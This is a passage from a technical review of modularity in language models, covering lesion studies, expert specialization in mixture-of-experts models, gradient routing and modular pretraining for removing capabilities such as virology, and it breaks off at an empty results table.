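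Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons specific to individual academic subjects. A simple linear classifier could identify a question's subject from a model's activations more than 85% of the time, but removing the neurons most associated with a subject doesn't selectively remove the model's ability to answer questions about it.

A classifier can identify a question's subject from neuron activations even when no single neuron is specific to that subject. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 100 neurons is 0.3 standard deviations more active on biology questions than on physics questions, and that their activations are otherwise independent. One neuron alone identifies the subject correctly 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, but a classifier that adds up all 100 is right 93% of the time. Because no neuron is specific to biology, there is no small set of biology neurons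 to remove.

A network may not depend on a single direction even when that direction carries much of the information about a quantity. In the networks that report motion or color, Saha and colleagues used a standard method to find the direction that best predicts the strength of motion, and another for color. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its quantity, and the two were nearly at right angles. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because the network relied on a subspace of about 15 dimensions for each function.

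Being able to read a trait from a model's activations does not show which part of the model to adjust. If a classifier detects dishonest answers with high accuracy, the direction it uses may be a by-product of whatever makes the answers dishonest. Researchers have to intervene on that direction to find out whether changing it changes the answers.

### From lesions to correlated responses

The code neurons in Armstrong and colleagues' study looked like a clean module, but measurements showed that they were pleiotropic. The damage matrix for English, Spanish, Chinese and code was nearly diagonal, but a column for arithmetic would have added a large off-diagonal entry. A damage matrix shows side effects only on the functions it includes. A developer who suppressed the code neurons to stop a model from writing programs would also make it worse at word problems, and would not notice without testing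 for that. None of these lesion studies measured effects on refusal, honesty or sycophancy.

In the study of cognitive domains, disrupting the physical-reasoning neurons impaired other domains about a quarter as much as it impaired physical reasoning. Side effects this small can still add up. In the leaky map from evolutionary genetics, even smaller ones produced a large correlated response because they were all in the same direction. Lesions don't show whether the side effects of training would also be in the same direction, because removing a neuron that two functions need harms both, whereas adjusting it to improve one function may improve or harm the other.

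A lesion is also a much larger change than a training step, and the two can have very different effects. Suppose a model answers honestly with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where one neuron supplies the score $s$. When $s$ is 6, the probability is 0.998. Removing the neuron lowers it to 0.5, but reducing the neuron's output by a tenth lowers it only to 0.996, so the lesion greatly overstates what a little training on another trait would do. A lesion can also miss a dependence. Suppose later layers use the higher of two neurons' outputs, and both outputs are 6. Removing one neuron changes nothing because the other still outputs 6, but raising one neuron's output by a tenth raises the result to 6.6.

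Separate directions don't guarantee independent training either. Saha and colleagues removed subspaces but didn't train the networks further, so the following is a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that a layer computes its activations as $h=Wx$, and that later layers read trait A as $r_A\cdot h$ and trait B as $r_B\cdot h$. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ that raises A on an input $x$ changes B on an input $x'$ by

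$$\Delta f_B=\eta\,(r_A\cdot r_B)(x\cdot x').$$

B does not change if the two reading directions are at right angles, even if both traits use every weight in $W$. Otherwise, B changes unless the two inputs are at right angles. The table shows this for two neurons, with $\eta=0.1$ and the same input of length 1 for both traits. The last column shows the result when the optimizer moves the weights into neuron 1 twice as far, as Adam and similar optimizers may.

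| How the traits separate | $r_A$ | $r_B$ | Change in A and B, plain step | Change in A and B, uneven step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By neuron | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | +0.10, 0 | +0.20, 0 |
| After a rotation | (½, ½) | (½, −½) | +0.05, 0 | +0.075, +0.025 |
| After a linear map | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | +0.20, −0.10 | +0.30, −0.10 |

In all three cases, a researcher who knew the right map could remove either trait without changing the other, a perfect double dissociation. But only traits in separate neurons stay independent under both kinds of training step. Traits that separate after a rotation behave like the cancelling map from evolutionary genetics and stay independent only under the plain step. Traits that need a more general map interfere with each other from the first step. The calculation covers only the weights that feed one layer, but training also changes the layers before and after it.

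## What experts in mixture-of-experts models specialize in

The lesion experiments on language models all used dense models. How well a mixture-of-experts model separates its functions depends on how the router divides text among its experts. If the router sent some legal text to an expert for medicine, retraining that expert could change the model's legal answers too.

### Domains or tokens

In 2024, developers who examined their own models gave conflicting accounts. The DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE teams reported experts that prefer particular domains, while the OpenMoE team reported that a given token tends to go to the same experts whatever its context. Mixtral's developers found that tokens from nearly all subsets of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, spread over the experts in much the same way. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes a debate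 between researchers who think experts specialize in broad subjects and researchers who think they respond to tokens and syntax.

The disagreement comes partly from different tests. According to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), Mixtral's developers compared how tokens from different domains were distributed among experts, while DeepSeekMoE's measured the effect of excluding the top experts. If excluding the top experts makes a model perform worse, its experts can't replace one another, but they don't necessarily divide text by subject. An expert that handled punctuation in every subject would also be hard to replace.

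The models also differ in how they route and how they were trained. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes experiments by Fan and colleagues in which routers that chose experts separately for each token often produced experts for shallow syntactic features, while routers that chose once for a whole sequence produced experts for subject areas. Most recent models choose for each token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest that Mixtral's experts show little specialization because of sparse upcycling, which creates experts by copying the feed-forward layers of a trained dense model.

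### Similar activations go to similar experts

Wang and colleagues argue that specialization comes from how a model represents text, not from the router itself. A router's scores are a matrix $P$ times the token's vector $h$, so the scores of two tokens can differ only as much as their vectors allow:

$$\|Ph_i-Ph_j\|\le\|P\|\,\|h_i-h_j\|.$$

They prove a tighter version that focuses on the directions in which the vectors vary most. Similar vectors therefore get similar scores, but similar scores don't imply similar vectors. In the earlier example of a layer with four experts, the token with the vector $(1,1)$ goes to experts 3 and 1. A token with the similar vector $(1.1,0.9)$ goes to the same experts, and so does a token with the distant vector $(1,3)$, whose scores are 1, −3, 4 and −2. In five pretrained models, pairs of tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, and pairs with different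 vectors sometimes did too.

Whether routing follows the token or its context then depends on which shapes the vector. In the first layers, the vector is close to the token's embedding, and attention adds context later. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in code. The word went to largely the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. They think OpenMoE's routing ignored context because the model had not been trained for long enough.

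Lasy and colleagues measured how well the token itself predicts which experts the router selects. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions. Predictions from the token alone scored 0.56 in a middle layer of OLMoE and 0.30 in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b. Adding the preceding token raised the scores to 0.63 and 0.36. Predictions from features of the activations, which include context, scored 0.74 and 0.73. Token identity therefore explains much of the routing in OLMoE, the smaller model, but much less in gpt-oss-20b.

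Routing also matches human categories only coarsely. Wang and colleagues took solutions by 60 models to 30 competition math problems, ran them through three mixture-of-experts models, and recorded the smallest set of experts that processed 80% of each solution's tokens. When two models solved the same problem, their solutions had about 60% of their combined experts in common, no more than when one model solved two different problems. How a model writes seems to affect the choice of experts about as much as the problem does.

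The experts that process a prompt may also differ from those that produce the answer. In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to process an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, but its expert use diverged once it began to answer the question. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single paragraph. Loss rose by less than 10% on prompts, but it rose substantially on text that included answers. Recording routing only on prompts could therefore miss the experts behind a trait that appears in answers, such as sycophancy.

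### Fine-grained task experts

Herbst and colleagues propose that experts specialize in narrow tasks, which may or may not belong to one domain. They first studied the neurons inside experts, using 58 concepts from four categories: parts of speech, LaTeX (a typesetting system), programming code and natural language. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, about half of them examples of the concept, and trained a simple classifier to recognize it from the activations of only $k$ neurons. They chose the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and other tokens. If the classifier works well with $k=1$, a single neuron tracks the concept.

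In a comparison of 12 models, experts scored higher than dense feed-forward layers, especially when the classifier used only one neuron. The advantage doesn't depend on using more weights per token, since OLMoE uses about 1 billion and scored higher than a dense relative that uses 7 billion. Scores were also higher in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts per token. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses two of eight.

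This comparison has a weakness, because Herbst and colleagues reported scores from the best layer for each concept and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best expert. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, which gives 1,024 candidates, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. A dense model has only one feed-forward network per layer. The highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, and models with sparser routing usually have more experts. Each expert's classifiers also used only tokens routed to that expert, so the router may already have removed some difficult cases. The experts probably contain more specialized neurons, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

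Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. For each one, they found the 20 passages in which the expert changed the residual stream most, and had a language model summarize its role in one sentence. Their examples include:

- an early expert in OLMoE that responds to chemical suffixes such as "-amine"
- an expert in ERNIE-4.5 that responds to "and" in phrases like "boots and the like" and makes "like" more probable
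- an expert in a late layer of OLMoE that closes LaTeX brackets
- an expert in Qwen3 that responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran

A few experts looked more like domain specialists, such as one in OLMoE that responds mostly to legal and patent documents.

They tested whether the descriptions predicted what experts do by using them to write new sentences, 20 for each of 30 randomly chosen experts in OLMoE. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should respond to "the" and make "room" more probable. In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. When a sentence was written for a different expert, the router left it out 80% of the time. The test measured contributions in normal runs, so it doesn't show what the model would lose without the expert.

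They also tested how narrow the specialization is by grouping the model's vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and scoring, from 0 to 1, how far the words each expert promotes deviate from its layer's average. For example, a layer might promote 100 word groups equally, ten from each of ten subjects. An expert that promotes only the ten groups in one subject scores 0.76 on both subjects and groups. An expert that promotes only one group from each subject scores 0 on subjects and 0.76 on groups. In the late layers of OLMoE, scores with 5,000 clusters were far above those with 10, as narrow specialization would produce. Finer clusters almost always give a somewhat higher score, so only the size of the gap counts as evidence.

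### Unrelated features in one expert

Lasy and colleagues dispute that one description can cover an expert. They call their alternative superposed specialization: an expert serves a collection of narrow features that have little to do with one another. To find these features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They then estimated how much each feature helps an expert to be selected. The expert's margin is its own score minus the score it has to beat:

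$$m_i(x)=h(x)_i-\tau_i(x).$$

If the router selects four experts per token, the threshold $\tau_i$ is the fourth-highest score among the other experts. A feature's contribution is its activation times the effect of its direction on the margin. If one unit of the feature raises the expert's score by 0.5 and the threshold by 0.1, and its activation is 3, the feature contributes $3 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 1.2$.

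Researchers took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert served a single domain, its 20 features would fall into one cluster. Twenty features drawn at random would fall into $50(1-0.98^{20})\approx16.6$ clusters on average. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. One expert responded to both C preprocessor instructions and names of herbs and spices, and another responded to both medical conditions and electronic components.

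The averages are closer to chance than to a single domain. They may be even closer to chance than they appear, because the chance figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size, and random features would fall into fewer clusters if some were much larger than others. However, features with unrelated meanings may need the same computation, and Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by meaning or by the processing they need. If experts group tokens by processing, what looks like a mixture of subjects may still be one task in Herbst and colleagues' sense.

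The two groups also tested their descriptions differently. Herbst and colleagues gave a second language model ten passages on which the expert was highly active and ten on which other experts were, and asked which fitted the description. Most experts scored above 0.8, but always answering "active" scores 0.67 on an evenly split test. In Lasy and colleagues' test, only 15 of 100 passages were positive, so always answering "active" scores 0.26. On this test, descriptions made with Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, and those of 19% of OLMoE's experts scored exactly zero because they were too narrow. Descriptions built from many features scored 0.49 and 0.60 respectively. Herbst and colleagues' method probably scored lower because the passages in which an expert has its largest effect show only one of its roles.

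### Why experts end up with mixed roles

Lasy and colleagues give two arguments for why training would put unrelated features in the same expert.

One argument is that features can share an expert with little interference if they rarely occur together, as with superposition in neurons. Suppose features for drug names and symptoms occur together in half of all medical sentences. They would often interfere if they shared neurons. A feature for circuit boards rarely occurs with either, so it would interfere less with the drug-name feature than the symptom feature would.

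The other argument is that the load-balancing term in the training loss, which favors an even spread of tokens over the experts, can work against domain experts. In a hypothetical layer with four experts and one expert per token, a batch might contain only legal and medical text in equal amounts. If one expert takes all the legal text and another all the medical text, the term $\sum_i f_iP_i$ is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. Spreading both kinds of text evenly over all four experts reduces it to 0.25. Training on this batch therefore favors splitting each domain across experts, and a following batch of code and fiction has the same effect on those domains. If every batch contained four domains in equal amounts, domain experts would already reach 0.25 and the term would not work against them.

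Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They write each token's vector as $\mu+\xi_i$, where all tokens share $\mu$, and show that when the balancing term is close to its minimum, $P\mu$ adds nearly the same amount to every expert's score. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the softmax nor the ranking, so whatever the tokens have in common, such as coming from legal documents, has almost no effect on the routing. They suggest this explains why Qiu and colleagues' experts showed no specialization by topic when the balancing term covered only small pieces of a batch.

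Neither group trained models to test these explanations. OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, enough for 4,000 documents of 1,000 tokens, so they should cover many domains. The balancing argument would apply to such a model mainly if its developers computed the balancing loss over much smaller parts of each batch. Wang and colleagues found no suppression of the shared direction in models trained without a balancing loss. The interference argument does not depend on batch size.

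If they are right, an expert is a pleiotropic unit, so removing the expert for C code and spices would change how the model processes both. Lasy and colleagues mention studies that found experts for particular languages, and one in which researchers switched refusals on and off through a small set of experts. These studies don't rule out pleiotropy, because an expert that takes part in one language or behavior may also do other things.

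Training an expert doesn't necessarily affect all its roles equally, though. Each expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, and if Herbst and colleagues are right that many of them track single concepts, the weights an expert uses for C code may be largely separate from those it uses for spices. The expert would then resemble a gene that has several functions but whose mutations each affect only one of them, and it would contribute little to a correlated response.

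The interference argument also implies that side effects will be hard to notice. If features share an expert because they rarely occur together, then text that contains one will seldom contain the other. A developer who adjusted the expert to change how it handles C code, then tested the model only on code, would miss any effect on recipes. Geneticists have the same problem when they measure mutants only in the environment where the mutants evolved.

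### Important neurons across expert boundaries

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for domain specialization in neurons instead of experts. They gave each neuron a score for how much it adds to the layer's output over all the text from a domain:

$$I_i=\Big(\sum_t \big[p(t)\,a_i(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\|w_i\|.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert for token $t$ (zero if the expert is not selected), $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $\|w_i\|$ is the size of its output weights.

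They used nine groups of text. Conversation, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each appeared both as open-ended text and as multiple-choice questions, while code appeared only as open-ended text. In each layer of six models, they selected the neurons that scored highest for each group. They then compared the sets from two separate samples of the same group, and also compared the sets from different groups. The table gives the range across the six models.

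| Neurons selected | Shared within a group | Shared between groups | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 51–68% | 8–13% | 1% |
| Top 6.25% | 58–74% | 15–24% | 6.25% |
| Top 12.5% | 63–76% | 22–31% | 12.5% |

So different domains rely on different neurons to a considerable extent. But 60 to 72% of the neurons in a group's top 6.25% were also in the top 6.25% for at least one of the other eight groups, so most of the important neurons are pleiotropic with respect to these categories.

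A text's top neurons depend on its format as well as its subject. Open-ended and multiple-choice texts in the same category shared 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with 61 to 67% for two samples in the same format. A set of "math neurons" found with multiple-choice questions would therefore miss many of the neurons that matter when the model writes out a solution.

Zhou and colleagues also examined how the top-1% neurons were distributed across experts. The tenth of experts with the most of these neurons held between 53 and 84% of them. To check whether two samples of medical text had overlapping top neurons only because the same experts were heavily used in both, they calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed its actual number of neurons but chose them at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expected overlap was 38%, compared with 66% observed. The two samples thus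 shared important neurons within experts as well as important experts.

Neurons that were important for only one group were concentrated in a minority of experts. For a typical group, 13 to 23% of experts held 66 to 83% of these neurons. These experts' share of the group's tokens was 4 to 26 percentage points higher than their share of other groups' tokens. But they also contained neurons for other groups. This can explain why some researchers found experts with domain preferences while others found no clear division by domain.

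Several differences may explain why this result appears to conflict with that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found no neurons specific to an academic subject in dense models. Zhou and colleagues required a neuron only to be among the strongest contributors in a domain, not to be much more active there than in other domains. Their groups also differed in language and format, and a neuron in an expert contributes nothing when the router does not select that expert.

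Zhou and colleagues tested the scores by removing neurons. Removing the quarter that scored lowest across all domains preserved 93 to 98% of the original performance in five of the six models and 91% in the sixth, GLM-4.7-Flash. In GLM-4.7-Flash, they also compared a version of their method that balances the domains with a method that removes a quarter of the experts whole. The two were within 1.2 points of each other on two programming tests, but the model that had lost whole experts scored lower on a broad test of academic knowledge (62 versus 69) and on a Chinese one (55 versus 68). The methods also select what to remove in different ways, so the gap may not come entirely from removing whole experts, but it fits the finding that each expert contains neurons for several domains.

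### Raising and lowering the weight of experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, tested what experts do by changing how much weight the router gives them. They used Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on three tasks: recognizing emotions in lines of television dialogue, answering exam questions from 57 subjects, and solving grade-school math problems. They distinguished two kinds of expert. A domain expert is one that the router selects often and with high certainty on a given task:

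$$S_i=(1-H_i)\,A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is how often the router selects expert $i$ on that task and $H_i$ measures its uncertainty. A driver expert is one whose routing score has a large effect on the model's predictions when the researchers shift it by one unit.

They then multiplied the routing scores of these experts by a factor such as 1.2 to raise their weight or 0.8 to lower it. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

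| Task | Domain experts raised | Domain experts lowered | Driver experts raised | Driver experts lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | +2.0 | −6.7 | +4.0 | −9.6 |
| Exam questions | +1.0 | −1.2 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Math | +1.5 | −2.0 | not usable | −6.6 |

The entry is missing because of an apparent error in the accuracies Hu and colleagues report. For each of the three models, the math accuracy is the same whether they raise domain experts or driver experts, although lowering the two kinds gives different results.

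All the remaining changes have the expected sign in every model, so the chosen experts affect accuracy on these tasks. Lowering their weight changes accuracy much more than raising it, which produces only small gains. Accuracy on the math test, which has 1,319 problems, has a standard error of about one point. Effects are smallest on exam questions, perhaps because the rest of the model can replace any experts the 57 subjects share.

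These results provide little evidence about modularity. Hu and colleagues tested each set of experts only on its own task, so lowering the weight of the math experts might have harmed emotion recognition just as much. They also didn't lower the weight of randomly chosen experts for comparison. The score for domain experts doesn't compare domains, so an expert that the router selects with certainty on all text would score highly for every task. Such experts may be common. Hu and colleagues found that general experts, with no strong preference, dominate on all three tasks. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in several other studies, where a small group of experts processes most tokens in every domain and only the less-used experts differ between domains. Changing one of those heavily used experts could affect almost everything the model does.

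### How much neurons change in post-training

Developers shape a model's behavioral traits mostly in post-training, after it has learned from a large body of text. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by preference optimization, which trains the model to produce answers that people or other models prefer. Zhou and colleagues used the fully open models OLMoE, OpenMoE and Instella to measure how much the ranking of neurons by importance changes between successive checkpoints in each phase.

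The typical correlation between neuron rankings was 0.939 for OLMoE and 0.842 for OpenMoE in pre-training, and 0.997 to 0.998 for OLMoE and Instella in post-training. A correlation of 0.997 means that a neuron moves by about 2% of the length of the ranking, compared with 10% for 0.939 and 16% for 0.842. The changes in pre-training add up, and the correlation between OLMoE's first and last pre-training checkpoints was only 0.337. Much of this reorganization happened inside experts, with neurons changing rank even when each expert's share of tokens barely changed.

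The median correlation for post-training is high, but Instella changed more during supervised fine-tuning. Between the base model and the version after this step, the correlation was 0.853 for Instella and 0.972 for OLMoE, so Instella's neurons changed about as much as OpenMoE's did between pre-training checkpoints. The rankings nearly stopped changing only after supervised fine-tuning.

This suggests that the division of labor among neurons is already in place before preference optimization begins. Neurons that matter for both medical and legal text after supervised fine-tuning will probably still matter for both after preference optimization, which is therefore unlikely to separate functions that already share neurons. A map of important neurons from one late checkpoint should also remain roughly valid for the next.

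A stable ranking doesn't mean that the model's behavior is stable or that correlated responses are small. The importance score squares each contribution, so it ignores the sign. If a neuron pushes the model toward refusing, and training reverses its output so it pushes equally hard against refusing, its score does not change. Small changes to many neurons can also add up to a large change in behavior without altering the ranking. In terms of the genetic equation, the result suggests that the matrix of effects $B$ keeps its overall pattern in post-training, but it doesn't show how large the response to selection is or whether the effects on two traits have the same sign.

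The ranking also comes from text about subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and none of these studies measured refusal, honesty or sycophancy. The closest is the emotion test, which measures whether a model recognizes feelings in a line of dialogue, not how the model itself behaves. Behavioral traits may divide among neurons differently from subjects. A model could use the same few neurons to refuse medical, legal and programming requests, or different neurons in each domain, and an overlap of 15 to 24% between domains is compatible with both.

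## Models trained to be modular

Ordinary training does little to keep a model's functions separate, and several groups have modified it to do so. Each method needs a signal of which examples belong together, such as document boundaries, labels on the data or separate datasets. The choice of signal matters for behavioral traits because training can separate only what the signal distinguishes.

### Experts chosen by document

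In most current mixture-of-experts models, the router chooses experts for each token separately. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) restricted the router to one shared pool of experts for all the tokens in a document. A document usually covers one subject, so document boundaries can be used in place of subject labels.

The router computes its usual probabilities for every token. The method averages them over the document and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the pool. It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and lets each token use its most probable experts.

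Suppose a layer has four experts, the pool holds two, and each token uses one. A document's three tokens have the routing probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1). The averages are 0.40, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.10, so experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The third token would have gone to expert 3, which is outside the pool. Its probabilities within the pool are 0.25 for expert 1 and 0.75 for expert 2, so it goes to expert 2.

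Wang, Bhagia and Min drew the pool size $d$ at random for each document, because a model trained with one pool size performed poorly with others. They also had to compute the load-balancing term over many documents. When it was computed over only a few, it spread the tokens of one document across different experts and made training unstable.

EMO and a standard model with the same architecture each have 14 billion weights, of which each token uses 1 billion. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that processes every token. To test whether part of each model could work alone, researchers ranked the experts for each exam subject by how much the router used them on a few sample questions, then deleted the lowest-ranked ones. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy and the standard model lost more than 10. With an eighth left, EMO lost about 3 points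 and the standard model about 15.

Modular training reduced general performance slightly. The complete EMO model scored 63.1 on a group of nine multiple-choice tests, against 63.9 for the standard model, and 57.9 against 59.7 on five tests that require written answers. It solved 12.0% of grade-school math problems, against 13.9% for the standard model, but did slightly better on one of the two exam sets.

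When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's groups were subjects such as health or US politics, while the standard model's were grammatical categories such as prepositions and definite articles.

These results show that a subset of experts is enough for a subject, but not that the subset serves only that subject. The main exam set has 16 categories, and 32 of the 128 experts are kept for each, so the average expert belongs to about four subsets. Retraining the physics experts could therefore change the model's answers in mathematics. A damage matrix would require removing the experts for one subject and measuring the model's performance on the others.

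Wang, Bhagia and Min fine-tuned 32 experts separately and put them back into the full model. The full model improved, but less than the 32 experts had on their own, possibly because the router could again send tokens to experts that had not been fine-tuned.

### Routers that receive labels

A developer who has labels can tell the router where to send each token. *MoE Routing Testbed* does this in small models trained on Wikipedia in eight languages, chosen because their scripts differ: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Each model has 32 experts and uses four per token, so every language can have four of its own. The study measures specialization by routing purity,

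$$\text{purity}=\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i},$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $f_i^d$ is the part of it that comes from language $d$. If 70% of an expert's tokens are Thai, it contributes 0.7 to the average. Purity is 1 if every expert processes a single language and 0.125 if all of them process an even mixture.

Sending every token to the experts for its language gave the worst predictions, worse than letting the router learn freely. Forcing only about half of the tokens to go to their language's experts, those that a classifier could most confidently assign to a language, gave the best. The others, which include digits, punctuation and names, could go to any expert. Text in different domains has some material in common, and a model wastes capacity if it must learn that material separately in each module.

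The testbed also provides evidence that ordinary experts mix domains partly because their load is balanced over too little text. Its experiments covered 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope. With balancing over a single sequence of text, purity rose only if the experts became unevenly used. Balancing over up to 64 sequences weakened this conflict between purity and even use and improved predictions, and the finding held in models 35 times as large. However, languages in different scripts are an easy case. Armstrong and colleagues found neurons selective for languages but none selective for academic subjects.

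*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* considers finer divisions, such as one expert for which country a city is in and another for where a language is spoken. It proves that a one-layer model can send each kind of question to its own expert, with each expert's size depending only on the number of facts and sentence patterns in its task. The proof constructs the weights by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find them. In experiments on artificial facts, experts matched tasks much more clearly when the training objective explicitly rewarded routing by task than when the standard objective was used.

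### Choosing which weights learn from an example

Routing determines which weights process a token. It is also possible to let all the weights process it but allow only some of them to learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method for this. Each example comes with a mask $m$ for selected neurons, and training replaces a neuron's activation $a$ with

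$$\tilde a=m\,a+(1-m)\,\operatorname{stop}(a).$$

The function $\operatorname{stop}$ returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient, so $\tilde a$ always equals $a$ and the model's prediction stays the same. The weights that feed the neuron learn from the example as usual when $m=1$, but receive no gradient through that neuron when $m=0$. Gradient routing can therefore freeze a weight for examples of one trait and let it learn from the others.

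To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to a model, route the relevant examples to those neurons during training, and then delete the neurons. They tested this on a small language model trained on children's stories, aiming to make it bad at predicting stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands but good at predicting all others. For comparison, they used data filtering, training a second model only on the other stories.

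When every forest story had a label, filtering was the most robust method, since the filtered model had the most difficulty relearning the topic from 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering, because the filtered model learned about forests from the unlabeled stories. But gradient routing made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

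Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage with missing labels to what they call absorption. Once labeled examples have taught the new neurons to predict forest stories, those neurons also help predict unlabeled ones, which reduces the remaining error and leaves less for the other weights to learn. In another model, they routed only the token for "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also associated with words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

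Absorption helps a developer whose labels are incomplete, but it also means a module can collect related things the developer wanted to keep. For example, deleting the California dimension would probably affect what the model says about Oregon.

In a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary text, so the deletion harmed virology no more than other text. They then repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two virology passages. After this, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text than before the deletion. An increase of 0.18 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 17%. The virology knowledge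 was therefore modestly isolated, but this appeared only after the repair.

### How much the core may learn

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train a model from the start to work without its modules, so it needs no repair. Their method, GRAM, gives each feed-forward layer a large core network and one small module for each labeled kind of data, with no learned router. On ordinary text, the core learns, and some batches also activate a randomly chosen module so that the core learns to work with one present. On virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns, but the core and the other shared weights, including attention, learn only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$, called the auxiliary spread.

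The effect of this parameter follows from the formula for a gradient step. Let A be the model's skill on virology text, and let B be any trait measured with the virology module switched off. Only the shared weights can change B, so for small plain steps the average change per virology batch is roughly

$$\overline{\Delta f_B}\approx\eta\,p_{\text{as}}\;g_A^{\text{shared}}\cdot g_B^{\text{shared}}.$$

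Training on virology cannot affect B at $p_{\text{as}}=0$, while at $p_{\text{as}}=1$ the shared weights learn from virology text as in ordinary training. A value of 0.5 halves the correlated response in each batch, but also halves what the shared weights learn from virology text, including general biology that the small module may not have room for. The virology skill that remains after removing the module is one such trait B, so a higher $p_{\text{as}}$ makes the full model better at virology but the removal less complete. Roland and colleagues used 0.3 for a model of children's stories and 0.5 for one trained on web text, code and scientific papers.

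The researchers measure performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on some kind of text means the model predicts it as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. In the stories experiment, four of 48 topics had removable modules. GRAM's average ratio on the topics it kept was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. With only the module for stories about alien encounters switched on, the ratio for stories about deadlines was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the filtered model. Both ratios are well above zero because stories about deadlines use mostly the same language as other stories. The core learns that language from the other stories, so it remains when the deadlines module is off.

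For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It performed about the same as separately filtered models on general text, the domains it kept and the domains it had lost. GRAM takes one training run to produce the five combinations they tested, while filtering takes five. A developer could switch on any number of modules without harming the others. When the researchers fine-tuned a small add-on for each domain, the add-ons interfered with one another when combined.

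When only half the data was labeled, the compute ratio for the removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons. Roland and colleagues suspect that absorption explains the difference but have not tested this directly. They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and removal was more complete in the larger ones.

These models were only pre-trained, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning and other post-training would strengthen or erode the separation. This is a large gap, because developers shape behavioral traits mostly in post-training. Roland and colleagues also point out that it may be impossible to separate two capabilities that overlap substantially.

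### Experts trained apart and combined later

GRAM trains all its modules together. Copying a whole model copies all its traits together, but developers could break this linkage if they could train modules in separate runs and combine them. Training three versions of each of four experts would take 12 runs and allow 81 models, and the developer could choose the best version for each trait independently.

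*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model designed to be modular. Each expert trains on its own dataset alongside a public model, and learns one row of the router's weight matrix from that dataset. Stacking these rows gives the router for the combined model. Training never involves choosing between two of these experts for a token, so their scores may not be comparable. *FlexOlmo* adds a bias term to reduce this problem.

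Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to post-training. They started from a general chat model with 7 billion weights and trained four experts, for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, each alongside a frozen copy of the original feed-forward layers. They then merged the experts with the original layers and trained only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning data. To test modularity, they replaced one expert with a better version or added experts one at a time. The table gives the resulting score changes in points.

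| Change | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
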